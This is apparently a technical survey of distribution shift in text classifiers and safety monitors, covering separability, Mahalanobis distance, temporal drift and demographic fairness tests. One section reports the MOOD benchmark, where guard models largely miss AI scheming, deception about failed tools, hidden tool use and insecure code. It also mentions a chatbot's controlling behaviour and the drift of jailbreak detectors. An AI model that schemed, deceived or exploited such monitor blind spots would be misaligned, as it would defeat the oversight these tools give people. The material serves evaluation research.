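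A claim of shift requires that the two datasets can be told apart, but this condition is easy to meet. Arora and colleagues trained logistic regression to distinguish pairs of datasets by the words in each text, ignoring their order. They also measured how well a RoBERTa classifier trained on one dataset did on the other. SNLI and RTE are collections of sentence pairs, and the task is to say whether the first sentence implies the second.

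| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC for telling the sets apart | Accuracy on the training dataset's own test | Accuracy on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (films) | Yelp (businesses) | 0.998 | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 0.998 | 98.2% | 88.9% |
| SNLI | RTE | 0.998 | 90.1% | 67.5% |
| RTE | SNLI | 0.997 | 75.1% | 82.0% |

All four pairs are almost perfectly separable, but the change in accuracy ranges from a loss of 22.6 percentage points to a gain of 6.9. (The SNLI and RTE figures are only roughly comparable, because SNLI has three labels and RTE two.) The change also depends on which set the classifier was trained on. A classifier trained on film reviews lost nothing on Yelp, while one trained on Yelp lost 9.3 points on film reviews. Separability is nearly the same in both directions, as one would expect, so it cannot explain this difference, and neither can any other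 measure that treats the two sets alike.

Nor does low separability mean that a shift is unimportant. When Arora and colleagues took the five most common categories of a news dataset as familiar and the other 36 as new, the same kind of word-based classifier reached only 0.72. Every text in the second set belonged to a category that a classifier trained on the first could not name, yet the sets were much harder to tell apart than two collections of reviews. (On Wikipedia articles divided in a similar way it reached 0.996.)

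Mahalanobis distance measures how far one point lies from a set of points, taking into account how much the set spreads in each direction. For an activation vector *h*, with μ the mean of the training vectors and Σ their covariance matrix, it is

*D*(*h*) = √((*h* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ))

Suppose *h* has two uncorrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. A vector that differs from the mean by 10 in the first number has a distance of 1, which is unremarkable. A vector that differs by 10 in the second has a distance of 10, which is far beyond almost anything in training. Li and colleagues omit the square root, compute the value separately for each training class, and take the smallest.

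An example's distance from the mean has to be compared with the distances of the training examples. If the vectors follow a Gaussian distribution with *k* dimensions, the average squared distance is *k*, so with 3,600 dimensions an ordinary training example lies about 60 from the mean, and very few lie near it. Developers therefore set the alarm threshold using distances measured on held-out familiar data.

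A large distance shows that something has changed, but inputs can also change without producing one. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance on its features to detect dogs, with an AUROC of 0.537. The classifier had not been trained to separate cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped. On models trained on ImageNet, keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions required the out-of-distribution images, and in one model, directions chosen for one dataset made detection worse on others.

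Neither measure identifies the factor that changed. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared several detectors on images from different kinds of shift. The detectors separated every kind well from the training data, but their scores for the different kinds overlapped heavily, and predicting the kind of shift from the score worked much less well. A researcher who reports a distance still has to check the factor directly, for instance by counting misspelt words or identifying languages.

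Comparing the classifier's outputs on the training data and the new data can also help. *Explanation Shift* calls predictions out-of-distribution if their distribution differs between the two. If a formatting change leaves the distribution of a probe's scores the same, it may not matter for that probe. However, this check misses errors that cancel out, and the score distribution also changes when only the class frequencies have changed.

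### Outside whose distribution?

A probe's base model is first trained on a vast amount of unlabelled text, and developers then fit the probe's weights on perhaps a few thousand labelled texts. Data can therefore be new to the probe but familiar to the base model, such as Swahili text when all the labelled examples are in English. The reverse can happen when a company trains a probe on internal records in a format that appears nowhere on the public web.

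If a probe trained on English threats also detects Swahili ones, it has generalised beyond its own training data, but probably only because the base model had learned to represent threats similarly in both languages. The result supports a claim about languages the base model knows, which may be enough for a monitor. It is poor evidence about a language missing from the training data of both the probe and the base model.

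Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) built the MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) benchmark around this difficulty in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. It tests guard models, which are language models trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. Developers have trained existing guard models on large safety datasets, so finding failures that are new to them would be a research project in itself, and the next generation of models would probably learn from any that were found.

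Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models and deliberately left certain failures out of the training data. They built these models from only a pretrained language model and MOOD's own training set, which has 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe and 533,620 general instruction-following examples. The prompts for the labelled conversations come from the public HH-RLHF dataset. One language model wrote responses at a target level of harmful intent, and another judged how harmful they were. Unlike training a probe, training this kind of guard model changes the weights of the language model it starts from.

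Seven test sets contain the failures the researchers held back. Four use unusual prompts: jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), deception about missing or failed tools, hidden tool use, and insecure code. The other three pair familiar prompts with new kinds of response, in which the assistant schemes, flatters the user to an extreme degree, or tries to control the user's actions.

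To check the separation, the researchers then had a language model judge samples from the training and test sets for the property that defines each test set, such as lying about a failed function call. The judge usually found the property in under 1% of the training samples, and the researchers attributed most of those matches to the judge's errors. They also checked that the test sets could not be identified by length and complexity alone. This is close to what the second, third and fourth conditions require, because the audit tests for the named factor itself.

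For each method, they set the alarm threshold to flag 1% of safe conversations of the familiar kind, then measured recall on unsafe conversations. They also added two detectors of unfamiliar data to the guard model. One uses Mahalanobis distance on the guard model's activations, and the other uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model trained on the safe conversations predicts a text. The combined score is the guard model's score plus a multiple of the detectors' score, and they chose that multiple without using any of the seven test sets. The results below are for guard models based on Google's Gemma 2 9B.

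| Unsafe test set | Guard model | Guard model with both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Deception about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Mean of the seven shifted sets | 31.3% | 39.2% |

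Feng and colleagues report averages of 38.8% and 45.7%, but these include the in-distribution set, so they understate how much the guard model loses under shift. The averages also don't show how much results vary between sets. Recall for the guard model alone ranges from 0% to 83% on sets that all went through the same audit.

The zero for insecure code has two possible explanations. The guard model may have learned what "unsafe" means but failed to recognise a new instance. Or the labels, which were based on harmful intent in ordinary conversations, may not have covered code with security holes, in which case the test used a different definition of "unsafe". Feng and colleagues included insecure code as a highly out-of-distribution case and describe it as a failure qualitatively distinct from those in training. The jailbreak result is easier to interpret, because an answer can be harmful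 whether or not the request was disguised.

MOOD also includes 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili. The guard model flagged none of them, but a model that never flagged anything in Swahili would get the same result, and the benchmark has no unsafe Swahili conversations to distinguish the two cases. With Mahalanobis distance added, the combined monitor flagged 98.4% of the harmless translations but only 1.8% of the insecure code. Unfamiliarity to the detector was therefore a poor predictor of harm.

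Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the distance measure cut the false positive rate to 7.6% and left average recall unchanged. Developers can therefore remove a known source of false alarms with only a few examples. But a few stray examples in a training set can also determine whether later data count as unfamiliar, which is a reason to search for them rather than rely on a general description of the dataset.

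Broader training data did not reliably solve the problem. Feng and colleagues trained guard models on the original data plus six of the seven failure sets and tested them on the seventh. For comparison, they trained separate models, each with one extra set, and counted a conversation as caught if any of them flagged it. Training on all six sets together did much better on hidden tool use and scheming, but the two approaches performed similarly on most sets. Much of the apparent benefit of diversity came from test sets that resembled one another, such as the two about tools.

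### What pretraining already covers

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their test sets are not outside the pretraining data. They argue that this matters less than it seems, because models learn which behaviour is benign and which is harmful mostly in post-training, the later stage that includes instruction and safety training. They cite the guard models' low recall as support. The argument is convincing for insecure code, because the guard model did not flag security holes despite whatever the pretrained model had learned about them. It is less convincing for the controlling responses, where recall was 82.7%. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a reporter to leave his wife. That incident inspired the test set, and the pretraining data may well include accounts of it. The guard model may also have succeeded because the controlling responses resemble unsafe ones in its training set.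 The benchmark was not designed to separate these explanations.

If Feng and colleagues are right about post-training, many probe studies have a further problem. Fomin's probe, for example, reads activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which may already reflect what the model learned about malicious prompts in post-training, including kinds absent from the probe's training data. Leaving an attack dataset out of the probe's training makes it new to the probe, but MOOD's restriction is stricter because it also excludes the base model's safety training.

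The same doubt applies to older test sets for text. Arora and colleagues began with a pretrained RoBERTa, so the film-review classifier's success on Yelp may come partly from RoBERTa's earlier exposure to similar writing. They didn't test a version of the model without that exposure. *From Approximation to Emergence* argues that broad pretraining data often improve transfer, but that the data a model receives in use still don't follow exactly the same mixture.

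Checking how far web-scale pretraining covers a given test set requires searching the pretraining data, which the developers of most leading models do not publish. Even with access, searching for exact copies would not be enough, since a model can benefit from thousands of similar reviews without having seen the ones in the test. The most direct control would be to train two base models, one with such text and one without it, and compare probes on both, but this is expensive. A cheaper option is to test on text written after the base model's pretraining data ended. The model can't have seen those texts, although it may have seen many like them.

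## Temporal shift

Temporal shift means that people wrote or labelled the test data at a different time from the training data. People may also label an example long after it was written. For instance, a moderator may label a 2021 post in 2025 under the 2025 rules. A classifier trained on 2021 labels is then tested on a rule that was not used to label its training data, even though the post itself is from 2021.

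On a platform that moderates posts, the passage of time can produce each formal kind of shift, and often several at once:

- Covariate shift: an election brings thousands of posts about vote counting, which were rare in the training data, and moderators judge each post as they would have before.
- Label shift: a harassment campaign raises the share of abusive posts from 1% to 5%, with the same kinds of insult as before.
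- Concept shift: drug dealers adopt a harmless emoji as a code word, so an advert containing it now breaks the rules. A new policy has the same effect on every post whose status it changes.

*DriftGuard* (2026) describes a moderation system for toxic comments that tracks different changes over time separately. One measure compares how often short sequences of words occur in an old and a new batch of comments. Others track changes in harm aimed at identity groups and in how much toxic content the classifier misses. Vocabulary can change without a rise in misses, and vice versa.

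Data changes over time because of events, new users, revised rules and changes in how it is collected, not because of the date itself. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) examined three large collections of web text that begin in 2013. The mix of subjects moved steadily away from that of the first year, but the sharpest change came in 2017, when Common Crawl, the archive behind all three, widened its coverage. The number of websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. Part of the apparent change in the web was therefore a change in which pages the archive saved.

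Knowing what caused a temporal shift helps to predict how later data will differ. An archive's expansion is a single event, but a seasonal topic returns each year, so last December's posts may be a better guide to this December's than last June's are.

### Building a time-based test

A test of how a classifier ages can follow these steps:

1. Sort the examples by the date people wrote them, and label all of them under one guideline, unless a change of policy is what the test is about.
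2. Choose a cut-off date. Train on examples from before it and test on examples from after it. Choices such as the layer and the threshold must also use only the earlier data.
3. Repeat with other cut-offs, using the same number of training examples each time. Otherwise a classifier with a later cut-off may do better simply because it had more data.
4. Remove near-duplicates that appear on both sides of the cut-off.
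5. Score each later period separately, and plot the scores against the distance from the cut-off.
6. Score a random sample held out from the training periods as well. The difference between this score and the later ones is a first estimate of what the passage of time costs.

Near-duplicates are easy to overlook. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) contains jailbreaks and harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts were built from only 76 reusable texts, each prompt with its own harmful request. Each text therefore appears about 39 times on average, and a popular one can fall on both sides of a cut-off. A search for exact copies would miss these repeats because the requests differ. Whether to remove them depends on the purpose of the test. Keeping them gives a better estimate of the miss rate in use, because attackers do reuse old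 jailbreaks. Removing them measures how the detector handles new ones.

### Ageing or a harder period

A classifier may do worse on later data because it has aged, or because the later data are harder for any classifier, for instance because posts have become shorter. Testing in the reverse direction, from later training data to earlier test data, helps to separate the two. In this invented example, the accuracy of a classifier trained on 2022 falls by 8 points in both scenarios:

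| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy if classifiers age | Accuracy if 2024 is harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2022 | 92% | 92% |
| 2022 | 2024 | 84% | 84% |
| 2024 | 2022 | 84% | 92% |
| 2024 | 2024 | 92% | 84% |

If the cause is ageing, the classifier trained on 2024 also loses 8 points when tested on the other year, but if 2024 is harder, it gains 8 points.

To put this in a formula, suppose accuracy depends on the quality *a* of the training year *s*, the difficulty *d* of the test year *t*, and a mismatch *m* that is zero when the years are the same:

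accuracy(*s*, *t*) = *a*(*s*) − *d*(*t*) − *m*(*s*, *t*)

Adding the two same-year accuracies, subtracting the two cross-year ones and halving the result cancels *a* and *d*, and leaves the average mismatch:

ageing: (92 + 92 − 84 − 84)/2 = 8  harder period: (92 + 84 − 84 − 92)/2 = 0

The formula is a simplification, since a difficult year may hurt some classifiers more than others. But a forward test alone can't distinguish the two scenarios.

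### Early evidence and Wild-Time

In a well-known early failure, a model that estimated flu cases from internet searches did very well in 2008 but was predicting twice the true number by 2013. Lazaridou and colleagues later found that language models are worse at predicting text from after their training period, and that their predictions get worse the later the text was written. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) describe both cases in *Wild-Time*, a benchmark of six tasks with dated examples.

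Its main test uses one fixed cut-off per task. A second version trains at each point in time and tests on the next few periods, which is closer to how companies update their models. To control for difficulty, Yao and colleagues also trained on data from all periods and tested on the same later examples. The figures below are for ordinary training and show accuracy, or AUROC × 100 for hospital deaths.

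| Task | Held-out data from the training periods | Later data | Later data, after training on all periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, from school portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 | 94.6 |
| Land use, from satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 57.8 |
| Hospital readmission | 73.0 | 61.3 | 57.2 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 91.0 |
| News category, from headlines | 79.4 | 70.4 | 78.1 |
| Subject of a paper, from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 | 52.1 |

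On five tasks, training on all periods recovered most or all of the loss, so the later examples were not much harder in themselves. Yao and colleagues conclude that difficulty does not explain the drops, but hospital readmission is an exception. There, adding later data to the training set made the result worse, so a lack of recent examples can't account for the fall of nearly 12 points. Class frequencies also changed over time in every dataset, which may explain some of the lost accuracy.

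Wild-Time can't establish how often classifiers get worse over time, because its datasets were selected for substantial drops in performance. Its more general finding is that none of the 13 training methods it compared, several of them designed for distribution shift, was consistently better than ordinary training.

### "Drift Happens"

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, asked whether some kinds of neural network age more slowly than others. They used three dated datasets:

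| Data | Dates | Periods | Task | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37,921 US school portraits | 1905–2013 | 104 single years | Sex | Accuracy |
| 300,000 Amazon reviews | 2014–2023 | 20 half-years | Star rating | Squared error, averaged equally over the ratings |
| Scientific papers on the arXiv preprint server | 2000–2025 | 26 single years | Which of seven subjects apply | Mean AUROC over the subjects |

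For the portraits, they trained four families of network in three sizes each: convolutional networks, residual networks, vision transformers and multilayer perceptrons, which have no built-in assumptions about image structure. They also froze nine pretrained image models and trained only a linear classifier on top of each. For the text, 12 networks of various designs took token embeddings from a frozen RoBERTa model as input. Another seven or eight pretrained language models were also frozen, each with a small trained layer on top, a design close to a probe.

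For each period, Holzinger and Colletti trained on 70% of the data up to and including that period. They tested on held-out data from that period and on all data from each later period. "Loss" below is the difference between the average score on the final training period and the average over all later periods.

| Model | Final training period | Later periods | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Portraits (accuracy)** | | | |
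| Large convolutional network | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 |
| Small multilayer perceptron | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 |
| ConvNeXt-S, frozen | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 |
| DINOv3-S, frozen | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 |
| **Reviews (error, lower is better)** | | | |
| Medium recurrent network | 0.696 | 0.824 | 0.128 |
| Small transformer | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.090 |
| DeBERTa-v3, frozen | 0.806 | 0.849 | 0.043 |
| **Papers (mean AUROC × 100)** | | | |
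| Small transformer | 98.0 | 95.1 | 2.9 |
| DeBERTa-v3, frozen | 92.6 | 86.1 | 6.5 |

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the networks that perform best on their own period rely on details specific to it, such as hairstyles, so their performance drops most on later data. Frozen models perform worse at first but decline more slowly. On the papers, where no design had much of an initial advantage, most models lost similar amounts, between 2.5 and 3.7 points.

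A model that loses less accuracy over time can still score worse on later data. The large convolutional network lost almost twice as much accuracy as the small perceptron but was still 17 points more accurate on later portraits. Stability also depended on the task. DeBERTa-v3 was the most stable model on reviews but one of the two least stable on papers.

The averages also combine very different results from different cut-offs. With a cut-off of 1905, every model scored between 44.7% and 50.7% on later portraits, which is about the level of guessing and leaves little room for a further drop. With a cut-off of 1944, the frozen models lost 21.4 points on average and the convolutional networks 16.7, the reverse of the overall pattern. With a cut-off of 1978, both groups did better on later years than on 1978 itself, by 4.4 and 5.3 points, which suggests that some years are easier.

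The design can't fully separate these effects. Each training set contains all the earlier ones, so later cut-offs come with more data. It also means that the tests on earlier periods are not true reverse tests, because the model has trained on those periods. The difference in training data also affects the study's plot of accuracy against time gap, in which all models end up near chance on the portraits. A gap of 100 years is possible only with a cut-off of 1913 or earlier, which leaves few portraits to train on. On the papers, the average loss of the frozen models shrank from 5.4 points with a cut-off of 2000 to 0.5 with a cut-off of 2024. The shorter gap probably explains much of this, but the larger training set may have helped.

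### Language models and safety classifiers since then

Thomas and colleagues avoided the problem of growing training sets by training a separate 411-million-parameter language model on each year's text in each of their three web collections. To remove the test year's difficulty, they took each model's loss on that year and subtracted the loss of the model trained on it. The remaining loss grew steadily with the distance between the training and test years, and it was larger when models were tested on later years than on earlier ones. Some of this asymmetry could come from differences in the quality of each year's text as training data, which the subtraction does not remove. If later pages made better training text for every test year, testing forward in time would look harder even if the mismatch were the same in both directions.

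They also scored finished models on dated test sets. GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model from 2026, did better on more recent news questions and worse on more recent scientific citations. The news questions end in 2020, so scores can trend over time even when the whole period is well before the model's release. Across 19 open models and 12 datasets, the previous year's score predicted the next year's better than older scores did. Predicting from the previous year's score instead of the average of all past years cut the mean error by about a third.

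The clearest result for safety classifiers comes from Piet and colleagues, who trained a jailbreak detector on the first month of their data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the fixed detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while one retrained every week on its own predictions, without new human labels, missed 0.3%. They warn that this retraining works only while jailbreaks change gradually.

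The dates in this test are partly simulated. For most of the jailbreaks, the researchers used votes on a website to infer how often people used each one, so the speed of the decline may differ in real traffic. They also assume that the correct label for a prompt never changes, which rules out concept shift.

A deployed classifier's accuracy can fall unnoticed. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out that a drop from 95% to 80% produces no error signal until true labels arrive, and they usually arrive late.

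### When the base model has seen the future

Testing a probe on later data involves a third date, the end of the base model's training data. If the probe's labelled examples end in 2021, the test posts are from 2023, and the base model's training text ends in 2024, that text may include the test posts or articles that explain their slang. Only test data from after 2024 are as new to the base model as deployment messages will be.

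*Drift Happens* used RoBERTa, which dates from 2019, to embed its dataset of papers, even for classifiers with a cut-off of 2000. The small transformers trained on these embeddings still averaged 93.5 on papers from the next 25 years. Holzinger and Colletti attribute the small losses on this dataset to RoBERTa having already learned the vocabulary. Piet and colleagues' detector has a similar advantage, because they fine-tuned it from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which is newer than the 2023 prompts. Its misses still rose, and might have risen faster with an older model.

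Here too, comparing probes on two base models can show how much pretraining helps. Suppose the probes are trained on labeled posts from 2021. With a base model whose pretraining data ends in 2022, accuracy falls from 90% on 2021 posts to 80% on 2023 posts. With one whose data ends in 2024, it falls from 92% to 89%. If the two models are otherwise similar, the newer model's pretraining on text from 2023 could explain why its drop is 7 points smaller.

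Two experiments show that a base model's training history can affect what a linear probe detects. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes to recognise when a model's knowledge was out of date, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.95 across six models. Identical prompts produced opposite probe outputs on models with different training cut-offs. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model in six stages, and a probe distinguished first-stage material from last-stage material with over 90% accuracy.

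The first of these papers also warns that a carelessly built probe may partly detect which year the prompt mentions. A safety probe could learn the same shortcut if most of its harmful examples came from later years than its harmless ones, so both classes should cover the same dates.

Updates to the base model can also affect a probe over time, because they change the activations for the same text. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) simulated small changes of this kind in the model embeddings that toxicity classifiers take as input, and found that these changes can break detection without visible warning. It recommends retraining the classifier after every model update.

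Few published studies, if any, seem to test safety probes on later data. Kramár and colleagues do not include later dates among the shifts they name for their Gemini probes. The nearest substitute is *Drift Happens*, which tested frozen language models on sorting papers and rating reviews. The drift was ordinary, and nobody was trying to evade the models.

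## Demographic shift

Demographic shift is a change in how common different groups of people are in the data. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, define it as a change in the marginal distribution of a sensitive attribute *a*, such as sex or age:

*p*(*a*) ≠ *q*(*a*)

A demographic shift is a change in the marginal distribution of groups, meaning each group's share of the data. If people over 60 wrote 10% of a forum's posts in the training data and write 30% of them now, there has been a demographic shift, whether or not they still write the same kinds of posts. If every group still writes the same kinds of posts, the change is a subpopulation shift, but Barrainkua and colleagues think that most real shifts combine several changes. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) distinguishes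 a change in the shares of known groups from the arrival of groups that were not in the training data.

### Whose demographics

Both surveys have in mind decisions about people, such as loans and hiring, where it is clear whose attribute matters. A text can involve several people. For a newspaper's comment filter, "the demographics changed" could mean any of these:

- Who wrote the text: more teenagers start to comment.
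- Whom the text mentions: after an election, the same readers write more about Muslims.
- Who labelled the text: the newspaper moves its labelling from its own staff to contractors in another country.
- Who uses the system: a newspaper in Nigeria adopts the filter.

The users of a system often write its inputs, as with a chatbot, but a scam filter's users receive messages that scammers wrote.

Researchers sometimes confuse the people a comment mentions with the person who wrote it. CivilComments is a large collection of comments on news articles. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world distribution shifts, uses a version in which annotators marked the identities each comment mentions, and it warns that these are not the commenters' own identities. Yet *Rectifying Group Irregularities in Explanations for Distribution Shift* (2023) describes the same annotations as the commenters' gender,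 race and religion. A filter that treats comments about Black people well could still treat comments by Black people badly, and CivilComments would not reveal the problem.

A change of labellers is unlike the other three because it can alter the correct label while every text stays the same. Suppose a share π*ₖ* of the labellers belongs to group *k*, and a member of that group calls text *x* offensive with probability *rₖ*(*x*). Then

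*p*(offensive | *x*) = Σ*ₖ* π*ₖ* · *rₖ*(*x*)

If 20% of one group and 60% of another find a post offensive, a panel drawn 90% from the first group and 10% from the second will have, on average, 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 24% of its members find it offensive. If the proportions are reversed, the figure is 56%, so the majority label from a large panel would change from not offensive to offensive. This is a concept shift because *p*(*y* | *x*) changes while *p*(*x*) stays the same.

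Real labellers do differ in this way. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), conservative annotators and those with stronger racist beliefs tended to see less toxicity in anti-Black posts and more in posts written in African American English. Labels also depend on what labellers know about a text. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) gave the same 1,351 tweets to three separate groups of crowd workers. Workers who saw only the text judged that tweets in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of their ratings. The figure was 33.1% among workers who also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and 30.1% among those encouraged to consider the author's likely race.

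A classifier trained on the first set of labels and tested on the second would seem to flag too much, even on the tweets it was trained on. Developers can reduce the problem by stating in the labelling guideline whose judgement counts and what labellers should know about a tweet's author.

### The arithmetic of a changed mix

Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of texts from group A and 70% of texts from group B. As long as each group's texts stay the same, overall accuracy is an average weighted by the groups' shares:

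90% A, 10% B: 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%
50% A, 50% B: 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%

Even if every text came from group B, accuracy would be 70%, so no change of mix alone can push it lower.

Now suppose the mix stays at 90:10, but members of group B adopt new slang and accuracy on their texts falls from 70% to 60%. Overall accuracy falls only 1 point, to 91.5%, even though the classifier now fails group B much more often. The original group accuracies were enough to predict the 10-point fall from the changed mix, but not this one. If accuracy is already reported by group, testing a new mix of the same groups therefore adds nothing. New information comes from testing groups that were absent before, or new texts from the familiar ones.

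This holds for accuracy but not for AUROC, which also depends on pairs of examples from different groups. In the four-score example from the first section, suppose the scores of 0.6 (positive) and 0.2 (negative) come from group A, and 0.9 (positive) and 0.7 (negative) from group B. Each group has an AUROC of 1, but the AUROC over all four is 0.75 because A's positive example scores below B's negative one. A change in the mix of groups can therefore push the overall AUROC below its value in every group. *WILDS* avoids AUROC by group for a related reason, which is that computing AUROC separately for each group assumes the classifier can use a different threshold for each.

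The satellite images in *WILDS* are a real example of a change within a group. Researchers trained a classifier to recognise land use in images from before 2013. On other images from those years, it was right 69.1% of the time for Africa, better than for any region except Oceania. On images from 2016 onwards, its accuracy for Africa fell to 32.3%, while the average over all images fell only from 59.7% to 53.0%. Reweighting the earlier results by region could not have predicted the drop in Africa. When half of the training images came from the later years, with the total unchanged, accuracy on the worst region rose to 48.6%, so the later images were not simply too hard to classify.

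### Building a test

One way to test for demographic shift is to leave a group out of the training data and test on it, but the choice of group matters. The Amazon task in *WILDS* trains on product reviews from 5,008 people and tests on reviews from others. It reports accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, so the classifier is at least that accurate for about nine in ten reviewers. This tests whether the classifier works for new individuals, but they may come from the same population as the reviewers in the training data.

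Another method keeps every group in both the training and test sets but changes how much weight each group gets. In the extreme case, one group gets all the weight. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022), a paper on Google's toxicity classifier, describes the CivilComments test this way. The lowest accuracy on any single group is the worst-group accuracy. If the groups cover all the data without overlapping, no mix of them can produce a lower accuracy.

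CivilComments-WILDS has about 450,000 comments, each rated by at least 10 crowd workers. The test divides the comments for each of eight demographic identities into toxic and harmless, making 16 groups. DistilBERT, a small language model fine-tuned on the training comments, correctly classified 92.2% of all test comments but only 56.0% in its worst group. Each group makes up a similar share of the training and test data, and *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) notes that every tested identity also appears in training. The 56.0% is therefore evidence of uneven performance across familiar groups, not of failure on a new population.

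Much of the gap arose because toxic comments were rare. When the researchers trained on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, worst-group accuracy rose to 69.2% and the average fell to 89.8%. The next table gives accuracies for a similar model whose training also balanced the two classes. The share of toxic comments is calculated from the group sizes in the test set.

| Identity mentioned | Share of comments rated toxic | Accuracy on harmless comments | Accuracy on toxic comments |
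|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 9% | 92.6% | 69.2% |
| Female | 14% | 90.0% | 73.7% |
| Other religions | 15% | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| Male | 15% | 88.4% | 75.1% |
| Muslim | 23% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| LGBTQ | 27% | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| White | 28% | 73.4% | 78.8% |
| Black | 32% | 72.2% | 79.6% |

The classifier wrongly flags harmless comments most often when they mention the identities that appear most often in toxic comments, as one would expect if it used identity as a shortcut. But harmless comments about race may also be harder to judge. A classifier trained only on comments that mention Black people would help settle this, but those comments make up less than 4% of the training data, too few to train one well.

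### Dialect, language and the two kinds of error

The work on dialect shows why a test should split each group by label. Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets, 77% of which annotators had labelled offensive. Its accuracy was higher on tweets in African American English (94.3%) than on those in white-aligned English (87.5%). Yet it flagged 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Overall accuracy hid these errors because most of the tweets were labelled offensive.

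Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found that all of them predicted abuse at higher rates for African American English.

Splitting by label also covers what *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* calls dependence shift, in which each group's share of the data stays the same but the link between group and label changes. If a harassment campaign raises the share of toxic comments among those that mention Muslims, the expected accuracy can be calculated from the old accuracy figures for toxic and harmless comments, provided that neither kind of comment has itself changed.

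In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) found a similar problem across languages. They tested five open moderation systems on public test cases in eleven languages and measured how well each system ranked hateful statements without slurs or swearing above harmless statements that resemble hate. Moving from the 0.6-billion-parameter version of the guard model Qwen3Guard to the 8-billion version raised the average AUROC in nine languages from 0.65 to 0.81. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi written in Latin letters it stayed at 0.54.

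The larger model flagged 19.9% of the harmless Hindi cases, its lowest false-positive rate in any language, but missed 77.1% of the hateful ones, its highest miss rate. False positives alone would therefore suggest that it served Hindi speakers best. Feng and colleagues' Swahili test can measure only false positives, because all its conversations are safe. Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge that developers built the guard models to judge requests to language models, not to moderate hate speech, so the models may score lower here than on their intended task.

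### Weak points of tests by group

Most datasets do not record who wrote each text. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) reports that no known dataset has labels for both toxicity and African American English, so it uses a model to infer dialect. Sap and colleagues did the same, with a model that associates words with census data for the places where people tweeted. Its estimates had a correlation of only 0.21 with users' self-reported race. Dialect and race are different, but the weak correlation makes the estimates a poor proxy for race. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) recommends human dialect labels over model-inferred ones.

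Random mistakes in group labels usually make gaps between groups look smaller. If a fifth of the texts assigned to group B really come from group A, the classifier above will seem to be right on 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 95% = 75% of group B's texts instead of 70%. But a model that infers the group from vocabulary makes mistakes that aren't random. It may select the texts whose words the toxicity classifier reacts to most, which would make the gap look larger. Sap and colleagues' classifiers labelled tweets in inferred African American English offensive or abusive more than twice as often as white-aligned tweets. When tweets were grouped by the writer's self-reported race, the ratio was 1.5 for the "offensive" label. The two figures come from different collections of tweets, so the type of group label may explain only part of the difference.

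When groups are small, their measured error rates can differ by chance. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten groups with the same true error rate of 10%. The best and worst groups differed by an average of 9.2 percentage points with 100 test cases per group, and 4.6 points with 400. The usual remedy is a bootstrap confidence interval, computed by repeatedly resampling the data, but in these simulations it never included the true gap of zero. Sabadin and colleagues recommend shuffling the results between groups many times to see what gap chance alone would produce. If the other groups have a 10% error rate, reliably detecting one group that does 10 points worse takes about 200 cases per group, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. These sample sizes apply separately to toxic and harmless cases.

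Groups may also differ in the topics and length of their posts. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of short posts and 75% of long ones, regardless of who wrote them. If 90% of group A's posts are short but only 30% of group B's are, the classifier's accuracy is 93% for A and 81% for B. Comparing posts of equal length would show no gap between the groups. The classifier still serves group B worse, and the remedy is to improve its accuracy on long posts.

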